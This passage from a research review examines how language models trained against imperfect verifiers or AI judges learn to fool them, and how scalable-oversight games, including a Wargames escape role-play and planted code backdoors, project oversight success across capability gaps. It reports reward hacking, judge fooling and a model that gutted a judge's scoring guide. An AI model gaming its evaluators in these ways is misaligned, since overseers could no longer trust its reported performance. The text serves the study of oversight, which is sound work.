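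Before training, about 13% of the accepted outputs were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on just one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems made that answer less likely. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, no problem made that answer less likely. The wrong share ended at 16%, within the margin of error of its starting value, and the network's accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. With GRPO, the wrong share fell by 10 points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second. An audit that counted the checker's errors would have given both checkers the same score.

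If this carries over to large models, training will tend to remove errors that fool a rater by chance, such as when the rater misreads one question, and to spread errors that exploit general weaknesses, such as a rater's trust in confident prose. General weaknesses seem more relevant to superhuman tasks, where raters have little besides cues like confidence to judge by. But Li and colleagues planted the errors themselves, using identical two-digit strings rather than different mistakes that shared a style. They suggest that the result may explain why earlier studies disagree.

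One of those studies, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), tested models from three families on programming tasks with real test suites that accept some wrong programs, using predictions registered in advance. Rewarded wrong programs did not become more common during training in any family, and they became slightly rarer in one. The gaps in a test suite differ from task to task, so this fits the idea that narrow errors don't spread. But the result concerns rewarded wrong programs as a fraction of all outputs, (1−*a*)*f*. That fraction can stay level while *f* rises if the model writes fewer of the wrong programs that the tests reject.

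What the policy already tends to produce also matters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths questions against seven AI judges and tried to predict which of a judge's known weaknesses the model would exploit first. When they chose the weakness with the highest fooling rate, they were right in 6 of the 12 runs where exploitation occurred. When they multiplied each fooling rate by how often the model produced that kind of output at the start of the run, and chose the highest result, they were right in all 12. The original model hardly ever produced such outputs, so the researchers had taught it to produce them at rates they controlled before the runs began.

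All the exploitation in those 12 runs happened on questions that were hard for the model. GRPO usually divides each push by the spread of rewards in the group, which makes the push on an accepted answer roughly √((1−*q*)/*q*), where *q* is the fraction of the group that the evaluator accepts. The push is about 0.7 if the evaluator accepts 65% of answers and 2 if it accepts 20%. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted error received about 2.6 times as much push on hard questions as on easy ones. Because difficulty here is relative to the policy, accepted errors would get little push on a superhuman task that the policy does well. They would get the most at the edge of the policy's ability, where people are also least likely to be able to check the work.

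Developers can't detect the problem by tracking approval alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training runs in which acceptance kept rising while correctness eventually fell, and shows that the same record of verdicts is compatible with different histories of correctness.

### A judge that approves 94% of answers when 20% are right

Measuring the effect requires a check on correctness that plays no part in training. Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses such a check in an experiment that trains Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each round of training, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them without seeing the correct answers. An algorithm then made the answers it had accepted more likely relative to those it had rejected. A separate program compared each final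 answer with the answer key, but neither the judge nor the training algorithm saw the result.

Models of this size can solve most grade-school problems if they reason step by step. Zhou suppressed the reasoning by turning off the models' thinking mode and asking for only a final answer and a short trace. This kept accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers that the judge could accept.

On the full test set of 1,319 questions, two rounds of training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The fooling rate rose from 0.651 to 0.906, and the judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after. By these figures, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from about 72% to 79%. About 80% of all answers were wrong, so after training the judge's approval gave almost no information about whether an answer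 was right.

The same model both answers and judges, so training might have raised the fooling rate just by making the model a more lenient judge. Zhou ruled this out by having the original, untrained model judge the answers given to 128 sampled questions before and after training. Its fooling rate still rose, from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion model and from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14-billion model. The 8-billion judge was the hardest to fool before training and the easiest afterwards, so the initial rates did not predict which judge would be safest.

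The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty. The new errors didn't rely on tricks of formatting or length. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes similar errors in fluent, confident solutions that set the problem up wrongly or make a calculation mistake.

They also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. The table gives results for one training run of the 4-billion-parameter model.

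| Judge | Fooling rate, before and after | *t* − *f*, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 0.651 to 0.906 | 0.313 to 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 to 0.833 | 0.360 to 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 to 0.766 | 0.377 to 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 to 0.568 | 0.270 to 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 to 0.918 | 0.207 to 0.051 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 0.438 to 0.552 | 0.311 to 0.086 |

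The panel accepts an answer only if models from three different developers all accept it, yet it passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, they would all have accepted about 24% of the wrong answers before training, so shared mistakes explain much of the panel's weakness at the start. By the end of training, each judge was so easy to fool that even a panel with independent mistakes would have passed about 47%.

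Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the panel's fooling rate from 41% to 73% and the rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change.

To confirm that the flawed reward was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with the hidden check as the reward and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than 1 point. With the judge as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points on the same questions while accuracy stayed flat. Wen and colleagues had seen a similar difference when they rewarded models for correctness instead of apparent correctness.

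The size of the effect is much harder to predict than its direction. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. In three of them the fooling rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82, and in the other two it did not rise. Even a perfect measurement of the starting rate could not have been used to predict which runs would show an increase. The models are also far smaller than today's leading ones.

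Generating many outputs and keeping the one an evaluator rates highest also applies optimisation pressure, and can produce a similar gap without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then had the same model judge them. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge selected the program it rated highest of the 16, the excess grew to 59 points, while the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

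A developer who lets an AI system revise prompts to raise a score is also training against an evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case in which one model was rewriting the instructions that another model, the judge, used to rate code. It replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge's replies stopped containing ratings. The software filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5 each time. Because human ratings tend to lie near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system promoted the placeholder as an improvement.

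### Two upper limits and what they leave open

Zhou derives two limits on how far such inflation can go. The first concerns the gap between an evaluator's pass rate and the policy's accuracy. The pass rate is *a·t* + (1−*a*)*f*, so subtracting *a* gives

gap = (1−*a*)*f* − *a*(1−*t*).

The second term accounts for right answers that the evaluator rejects, which can only shrink the gap. Since *f* cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*. An evaluator can overstate a policy's accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, which make up 1 − *a* of the total.

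| Qwen3 policy | Accuracy before training | Limit, 1 − *a* | Gap after training | Fooling rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| 4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |

Evaluators can't overstate a policy's accuracy by more than its error rate. If a superhuman policy is right 99% of the time on some kind of task, evaluators will overstate its accuracy by at most one percentage point, however easily they are fooled.

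The limit offers no protection against a single serious error, because it applies to the gap and not to the fooling rate. With reasoning allowed, the gap was under 9 points, yet the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. A policy that is right 99% of the time could have all its errors accepted without exceeding the limit. Calculating the limit also requires the policy's true accuracy, which nobody would know. Harder tasks would lower that accuracy and loosen the limit again.

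The other limit applies to a judge that works out its own answer before using the policy's and accepts only if the two match. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it reached the same wrong answer itself, so its fooling rate cannot exceed 1 − *s*, where *s* is the fraction of the problems in question that it solves correctly. Qwen3-4B, allowed to reason, solves about 93% of the grade-school problems, so its limit is about 0.07.

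Zhou tested this on the answers that had fooled the same model. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject if unsure, left its fooling rate at 0.719. A rate so far above 0.07 means that the judge's supposedly independent solution was following the policy's answer. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, with the policy's answer still in view, and the fooling rate fell to 0.012. That test had fewer than a hundred wrong answers, so the rate represents about one mistake. A stricter version, in which the judge never saw the policy's answer, gave almost the same rate on the full test set and accepted 97% of right answers. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Wahi similarly found in production that rewriting a judge's scoring guide soon stopped helping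 over six rounds, and that only constraining the order in which the judge wrote its output gave a reliable gain.

The guarantee depends on the judge being able to solve the task. If *s* falls to zero, the limit rises to 1 and rules nothing out. The judge also rejects more right answers as *s* falls, because it can recognise a right answer only by finding it. Suppose that *s* is the same on all problems and that a judge's wrong answer matches the policy's wrong answer one time in six, roughly the rate that 0.012 and 0.07 imply. A judge that solves 10% of problems then accepts 10% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. Its approval would be evidence that an answer is wrong, and training on it would reduce accuracy. On these assumptions, this happens when the judge solves fewer than one problem in seven.

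Zhou's coding experiment gives some evidence of the same failure. It measured how far a judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate with 16 programs to choose from. Making the judge write its own solution first reduced this gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

For human evaluators on the hardest superhuman tasks, *s* may be close to zero. An AI judge as capable as the policy could still answer first, but Zhou acknowledges that this protects less if the judge and policy tend to make the same mistakes. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match exactly. Proofs, research plans and safety cases have no such answer, so Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research.

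### What rewarded errors teach

Researchers disagree about what a policy learns from these rewards beyond the particular errors that earned them. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra argued in 2022 that fallible raters reward deception, because a model that knows better is rewarded more for telling them what they already believe. A capable model that understood its training would therefore learn to work out what raters want to see, which Cotra calls playing the training game. More careful raters would change its methods without removing the incentive. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, from the same year, argued that reward reinforces whatever behaviour led to it and need not produce a model that pursues reward for its own sake. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner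 adds that models caught gaming their tasks have almost always found unintended solutions, and that when Anthropic nudged a model towards altering its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. The writer Gwern objects more strongly to Turner's view, and *when is reward ever the optimization target* records Gwern's position that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Neither Cotra nor Turner names a fooling rate at which the effect would matter. Cotra's argument needs only "a few such situations" in training, so any rate above zero might be enough, and Turner's doesn't depend on the rate. The disagreement matters most for tasks unlike those in training. A policy that has only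 picked up certain errors should fool evaluators mainly where those errors fit, but one that has learned to predict its evaluators could find new errors that they would accept. Rates measured on familiar tasks would then be too low.

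## Curves that project oversight success to larger capability gaps

Training can raise a policy's fooling rate without improving its ability. Projecting that rate to superhuman tasks also requires knowing how it changes as the capability gap between policy and evaluator widens. The studies of human raters can't show this, because each measured only one gap per task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to draw the curve. It had 14 language models of different strengths oversee one another and fitted lines to the results.

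### Ratings for overseers and the systems they oversee

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game with two players. The overseer takes the evaluator's part and wins if it catches the other system or reaches the right verdict. Otherwise the system wins. The models played both roles against one another, and the researchers turned the win rates into Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. A model has two ratings in each game: E_G for its skill as overseer and E_H for its skill as the system overseen. The overseer's chance of winning is

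*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as the system wins 50% of games. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the higher-rated side's odds of winning by ten, so an overseer rated 400 points below the system wins one game in 11, and an overseer rated 800 points below wins one in 101.

The formula compares two ratings within one game. A projection also needs a link between a model's rating in the game and its general ability, for which Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena. They assume that the link has three parts. Below some level of general ability, *g*₁, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements don't help. Above a higher level, *g*₂, it already plays as well as the game allows, as two perfect players of noughts and crosses do when they draw every time. Between the two levels, the rating rises in a straight line:

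- E = E₁ if *g* is at or below *g*₁
- E = E₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- E = E₂ if *g* is at or above *g*₂

The slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point it gains in general ability. If α is 1, a model that gains 100 points in Chatbot Arena also gains 100 points in the game, and if α is 0, general ability has no effect on its game score.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game with a known best strategy. Players take turns adding one to four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The models wrote programs that played each other. The ratings followed the expected shape, including both flat ends, though some weaker models deviated from it. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters to decide whether a curve needed flat ends or could be a straight line.

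### Four games with different slopes

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | System's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one player who is secretly working against them | Rises, more steeply than the system's | Rises |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters has the right answer, without seeing the source text | Rises on three of four question sets | Flat |
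| Backdoor Code | Flag a program in which the system has planted a hidden flaw | Almost flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its developer in a role-play that a third model referees | Rises | Mostly flat |

The last column matters most for human oversight, because a human evaluator's ability stays roughly constant while models improve. In two of the four games, a more able system had hardly any advantage over a given overseer. Engels and colleagues expected this for debate because of its adversarial set-up, in which skill at arguing helps the debater with the right answer as much as the one with the wrong answer. The overseer's own slope matters when developers can replace the overseer with a better model.

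The steep line in Backdoor Code is weak evidence about the fooling rate, although it looks like the most worrying result. The system had up to five attempts to write a program that passed the original tests but gave a wrong output on one chosen input. If every attempt failed, the overseer won by default, so the system's win rate is the share of problems on which it produced a working flaw, multiplied by the share of those flaws that the overseer missed. More able systems produced working flaws much more often, but the overseer was no more likely to miss a working flaw written by a more able system.

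Suppose the overseer always misses 40% of working flaws. A system that produces a working flaw on 30% of problems wins 12% of its games, and one that does so on 90% wins 36%. The second system's rating is about 250 points higher, but the fooling rate is the same. The rating also has a ceiling, because even a system that produces a working flaw every time wins only 40% of its games. A straight line extended past that ceiling would make oversight look much worse than it is.

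This is some of the best evidence that a wider capability gap need not raise the fooling rate, but it comes from an easy setting. Engels and colleagues note that their planted flaws were often obvious to humans, while real attacks can stretch across several files. The rules they describe also score the overseer only on flawed programs. An overseer that flagged everything would score well, so the ratings don't measure *t*, the fraction of correct outputs it would accept.

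### Overseeing in small steps

If a large capability gap makes oversight hard, developers could try to cross it in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The overseer has to succeed at every stage, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage.

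Smaller steps make each game easier but add more chances to fail. In the simplest case, both slopes are 1 and the overseer has an advantage of *h* game points over a system of equal general ability. If *n* equal steps cover a total gap of *D* points, the chance of overall success is

[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *h*)/400))]^*n*.

| Total gap *D* | Overseer's advantage *h* | One step | Two steps | Best number of steps |
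|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9% | 6% | One, 9% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | Two, 58% |
| 800 | 400 | 9% | 25% | Four, 33% |

Engels and colleagues prove that when the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, a single step always works better than nesting. With a 400-point advantage, success still falls from 58% to 33% as the capability gap doubles, although nesting helps a good deal at the larger gap.

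Engels and colleagues then put the slopes and starting levels from their own games into the calculation and chose the best number of steps for each. For a gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so the judge's verdict carries almost no information at this gap, even though debate has the highest success rate of the four.

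The figure for Wargames is low mainly because weak overseers do badly in that game against almost any opponent. Growth in the system's skill can't be the main cause, because the system's line is mostly flat. The figure would therefore change little if the gap between the two players widened, but a lot if the overseer improved.

### What the estimates assume

The models in the experiment had Chatbot Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no overseer faced a system more than 274 points above it. All the estimates for a 400-point gap are therefore extrapolations. In Backdoor Code, the strongest systems won no more than about half their games against the weakest overseers, and the projected drop in oversight success to 10.0% occurs beyond the gaps that were tested.

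Small differences in slope matter a lot over that range. Suppose an overseer and a system start with equal ratings in a game, and only the system improves.

| Gain in the system's general ability | Overseer's success, slope 0.5 | Overseer's success, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 43% | 36% |
| 400 points | 24% | 9% |
| 800 points | 9% | 1% |

At a gap of 100 Elo points, the two slopes give success rates only 7 percentage points apart. Engels and colleagues played 50 Wargames for each pair of models, and over 50 games chance alone typically shifts a win rate by about 7 percentage points. Their debates used 20 questions from each question set, so chance typically shifts those win rates by about 11 percentage points. Fitting one line to many pairs of models reduces this error, though the models also differ in ways other than general ability. An error of 0.5 in the slope changes the odds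 of success by a factor of about three at a gap of 400 Elo points and about ten at 800.

The estimates also leave out the flat ends of the curve, which could bias them in either direction. If the slope is 1 but the system reaches the limit of the game after gaining 200 points, the overseer's success stays at 24% however large the gap becomes. If an overseer reaches its limit first, replacing it with a more able model stops helping, and nested oversight does worse than the estimates suggest.

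Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes the steps are independent. If the same kinds of case are hard at every step, the overseers tend to succeed or fail together, and the product understates the chance that they all succeed. But if a model that only just passed one step makes a poor overseer at the next, the product overstates it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink.

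The systems in these games tried to defeat oversight because their prompts told them to. Training them to do so would have been more realistic, but outsiders can't train many of the models because they are proprietary. Experiments on training against an evaluator suggest how much the games miss by relying on prompts. One can treat each wrong output as a game that the policy wins if the evaluator accepts it, and convert the change in fooling rate into Elo points. The rise that Wen and colleagues found after RLHF then equals about 140 points on code and 170 on reading. In Zhou's experiment with grade-school maths, training added about 285 points to the 4-billion-parameter model's rating.

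The policies' accuracy hardly changed in these cases, so training lifts a policy above the fitted line without changing its general ability. With a slope of 1, a lift of 285 points has the same effect as a capability gap wider than any Engels and colleagues measured. A curve based on prompted models will probably overestimate oversight success for policies trained against their evaluators.

Chatbot Arena ratings, which serve as the axis of general ability, may also be misleading because they are based on users' preferences. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators' approval can rise when accuracy does not, so a model could gain rating points by getting better at pleasing people without becoming more capable. Engels and colleagues suspect that something similar is behind the weaker models' uneven results in the counting game.

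### Jumps, thresholds and trends that reverse

All of these calculations assume that skill grows steadily over the range that matters. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave reasons to doubt this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, epidemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game, wrote nine flawed reward functions, and varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned more of the flawed reward but did worse on the true goal, and in four of those five the decline was abrupt.

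In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average journey time and the flawed reward was a high average speed. Smaller agents let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, which raised both the average speed and the average journey time. Measurements on the smaller agents did not indicate that this would happen, because those agents had never stopped the car on the ramp. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends would not catch every case of reward hacking.

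A high correlation between the flawed reward and the true one did not prevent exploitation either. In most of the simulations, the two stayed strongly correlated even in agents that had learned to exploit the difference. But the networks were small, the simulations were narrow, and the researchers had chosen the reward functions for their flaws. The results show that jumps can happen but don't show how common they are in language models.

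In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models of several sizes on programming problems with a flawed test suite. By the end of training, 8% of the outputs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the flawed tests while failing nearly all of the full ones, compared with 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion. This looks like a jump, and the paper calls the pattern threshold-like.

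The same figures look much smoother as odds. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the odds of such an output grew by a factor of about 2.9 for each doubling in size. From 7 to 14 billion, they doubled. Under the Elo formula, when the odds grow by a constant factor, the percentage follows an S-shaped curve, staying low for a while and then climbing quickly through the middle. The apparent threshold may therefore be a smooth trend plotted on an unsuitable scale, though three sizes are too few to tell. A straight line through only a few low percentages would have badly underestimated the later ones.

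Other studies find that hacking declines with model size. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their simplest reward scored only the form of the response and favoured refusals. A much larger model, used as the judge of true quality, classed 42.6% of outputs as reward hacking at 2 billion parameters, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. Extrapolating the odds from the first three sizes would have predicted about 7% for the largest model, but the decline almost stopped after 8 billion. The judge also rated 55% of the largest model's outputs as worse than the ones that model gave before reinforcement learning.

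Yao and colleagues also compared three training algorithms under a more extreme reward. DAPO's hacking rate was 67% at 2 billion parameters, about the same as the worst algorithm's, but 45.5% at 8 billion, the lowest of the three. A developer who chose an algorithm by testing small models would have rejected the one that had the lowest hacking rate in larger models.

A method that reduces a fault in smaller models can make it worse in larger ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model to agree with itself, using models that already had particular faults. These methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the runs on 70-billion-parameter models, where hacking increased by 23% on average. The paper suggests that larger models may carry out reward-hacking strategies more coherently,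 which would make the behaviour harder to disrupt.

### Harder tasks and what declining rates mean

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A hacking rate is usually a share of all outputs, (1−*a*)*f* in the notation used earlier, so it can fall when the policy makes fewer errors, even if the evaluator is just as easy to fool. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), for example, had coding agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see the tests of each feature, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together.

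Agents built on more capable models had a smaller gap between their scores on the visible and hidden tests. But almost all the agents, weak or strong, scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so as an evaluator the visible test suite accepted nearly everything, right or wrong. The gap narrowed because stronger models wrote better software, not because the tests got better at catching errors.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual results. Even so, if people give more able models longer projects, the gap would tend to shrink with ability and grow with length, and a projection based on ability alone would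 leave out the effect of length.

Exploit rates may also jump as tasks get longer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave agents tasks that required chains of up to seven steps. The rate of exploits rose moderately up to four steps, climbed sharply at five and then levelled off. The paper suggests that agents stop checking their own work at that point. The rate rose much more steeply with chain length in models trained mainly with reinforcement learning for reasoning.

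There may be no trend to extrapolate across model generations. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found no significant change in the reward hacking rate over time across the models it tested. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability increased. Developers change their training methods between generations, so differences between released models reflect both capability and whatever the developers fixed.

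### Predictions that have worked

Researchers have had more success when they hold the tasks and the flaw in the evaluator fixed. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict how many training steps would pass before at least half of a model's outputs exploited a known loophole in a set of programming problems. For each problem, their simulator stores the chances that the model will give a correct answer, exploit the loophole or do something else, but it doesn't represent the model's parameters. It draws answers at random, works out which ones training would reinforce, and adjusts the chances for every problem.

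Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten training runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and applied it to eight unseen training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model. It predicted the typical step at which hacking took over with an error of about 11%. Forecasting from five real runs of each plan gave an error of about 24%, because repeated runs of the same plan vary so much.

The model's hacking rate before training was a poor predictor of when it would reach the halfway point. Some models that started with a higher rate took much longer to get there. The order of the problems and the number of answers per problem also affected the timing. Hacking took over sooner when the easy problems came first than under many other orderings. The researchers used the simulator to choose four orderings that delayed the takeover by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones. A measured starting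 rate is therefore useful for prediction only when combined with a model of how training will change it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a smooth law for a related quantity, the improvement in a policy's true quality when it is optimised against a reward model. They varied how far the policy could move from its starting point, *K*, and how many comparisons the reward model had learned from, *M*. The improvement grew roughly in proportion to √min(log *M*, *K*), which fitted their data closely (R² of 97% to 99%). Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. The paper builds on experiments by Gao and colleagues, which found that true quality first rises with optimisation and then stalls or falls.

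More data also helps slowly under the formula. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. But Aouad and colleagues used a single policy model, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the truth. Their law varies smoothly with optimisation pressure and the amount of feedback, but it doesn't describe what happens as the policy becomes more capable than the evaluator.

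It may be easier to predict which problems will emerge than how common they will be. The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of exploits and tried to estimate its exploit rates while they were still very low. The early estimates were between a hundred and a hundred thousand times too small. But the trend in those estimates over the first few checkpoints separated the six cases in which an exploit later became common from the ten in which it did not. EleutherAI warns that this was an easy test, because most of those ten cases came from models that had not trained on exploits.

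Beigi and colleagues found another early signal of test exploitation by asking models about fixed examples of flawed programs during training. They scored whether a model recognised that a program was wrong, predicted that the tests would pass it and could explain why. Twenty training steps later, high-scoring checkpoints that had been exploiting the tests less than 5% of the time averaged 37%, while low-scoring checkpoints that had been exploiting them 15% to 30% of the time averaged 25%. Predicting from the earlier exploitation rates alone would have put the two groups in the wrong order.

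These forecasts all depend on gold labels. Deng and colleagues used complete test suites to label the outputs in their reference runs, and Beigi and colleagues used one to measure the outcome they were predicting. Without such labels for superhuman tasks, a forecaster would have to apply a curve fitted to easier tasks.

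## Experiments that separate the evaluator's ability from the capability gap

The Elo formula that Engels and colleagues used depends only on the difference between the evaluator's rating and the policy's. It is an example of the gap account, in which this difference in capability determines how often the policy fools the evaluator. In the rival evaluator account, the fooling rate depends mostly on the evaluator's own ability and much less on the policy's.

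If the fooling rate depends on the capability gap between the policy and the evaluator, human raters will be fooled more often as models improve, and a rate measured today will underestimate the rate for superhuman AI. If it depends only on the evaluator's ability, today's rate should also hold for more capable policies, apart from the effect of training. An AI judge that improves in step with the policy should be fooled at a constant rate in the first case and at a falling rate in the second.

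Experiments that change only the judge can't separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the capability gap, because weakening a judge also widens the gap. Kenton and colleagues (2026), for example, found that a policy exploited a fixed judge faster when the judge was weaker, but either effect could explain that result. To separate them, researchers have to combine several policies with several judges, so that some pairings have similar gaps but different judges.

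### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* uses this design with two policies and eight judges. The policies are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of held-out grade-school maths problems before the runs. The judges are Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer, and the policy's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes, this is correct" over "No". Wang set the acceptance threshold for each policy and judge pair so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers, which makes the starting fooling rates comparable.

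Wang's main measure is the fooled fraction,

*h* = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR is the fooling rate and FPR₀ its value before training. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, *h* is 0.5, because the rate has covered half the distance to 100%. The depth of fooling is the average *h* over training steps 101 to 150, and the pace is the number of steps until *h* reaches a threshold.

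Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The capability gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. It measures the judge's lead over the policy, so a larger gap should make the judge harder to fool.

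Wang chose two comparisons in advance. In one, the 3-billion Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the 7-billion Qwen judge had a lead of 1.49 over the larger policy. If the gap account were right, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion judge. Instead, it reached *h* = 0.5 after 26 steps, about 3.5 times sooner than the 7-billion judge, which took 90. That ratio is fragile because the threshold is just above the level at which the 7-billion judge settled, but at a threshold of 0.3 the ratio was still 2.6. In the other comparison, the judge with the larger lead also gave way sooner, by a factor of 1.9.

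Across all 12 pairings, judges with a lower AUC tended to be fooled more deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between how deeply a judge was fooled and the judge's lead was weaker (−0.30, interval −0.80 to 0.34) and compatible with no relationship. This favours the evaluator account, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero, and neither measure clearly predicted the pace. Wang concludes that 12 pairings cannot formally separate the accounts.

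More pairings of the same kind might not settle the matter, because AUC depends on the policy as well as the judge. Wang calculated it from a judge's scores on one policy's answers, and all four judges that assessed both policies in the main comparison had a lower AUC on the stronger policy's answers. This measure of the evaluator's ability therefore already includes part of the capability gap. With only two policies, the lead is also just the log-odds of AUC minus one of two constants, so AUC and the lead rank the judges of any one policy in the same order.

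The most important limit for superhuman tasks is that the experiment provides almost no evidence about a policy far more capable than its judge, because all the judges roughly matched or exceeded the policy. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception paired the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6-billion judge from the newer Qwen3 family, but the two were almost level in ability: the judge solved 58.5% of the held-out problems and the policy 61%. This judge's fooling rate rose from 55% to 99%, much like that of the 1.5-billion judge with the same policy (56% to 98%), and it rose no sooner. Both rates ended so close to 100% that their final levels could hardly have shown an effect of the gap.

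### Projecting final rates from starting ones

Wang's figures also allow a direct test of projection, which is to predict the later rates in this table from the starting rates alone.

| Policy | Judge | Starting fooling rate | Rate in steps 101–150 | Growth in the odds of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 5 times |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 54% | 4 times |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 26.5% | 86% | 17 times |
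| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 26.8% | 89% | 22 times |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 76% | 8 times |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 78% | 6 times |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | over 80 times |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | over 80 times |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 12 times |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 91% | 9 times |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 55% | 99% | over 50 times |
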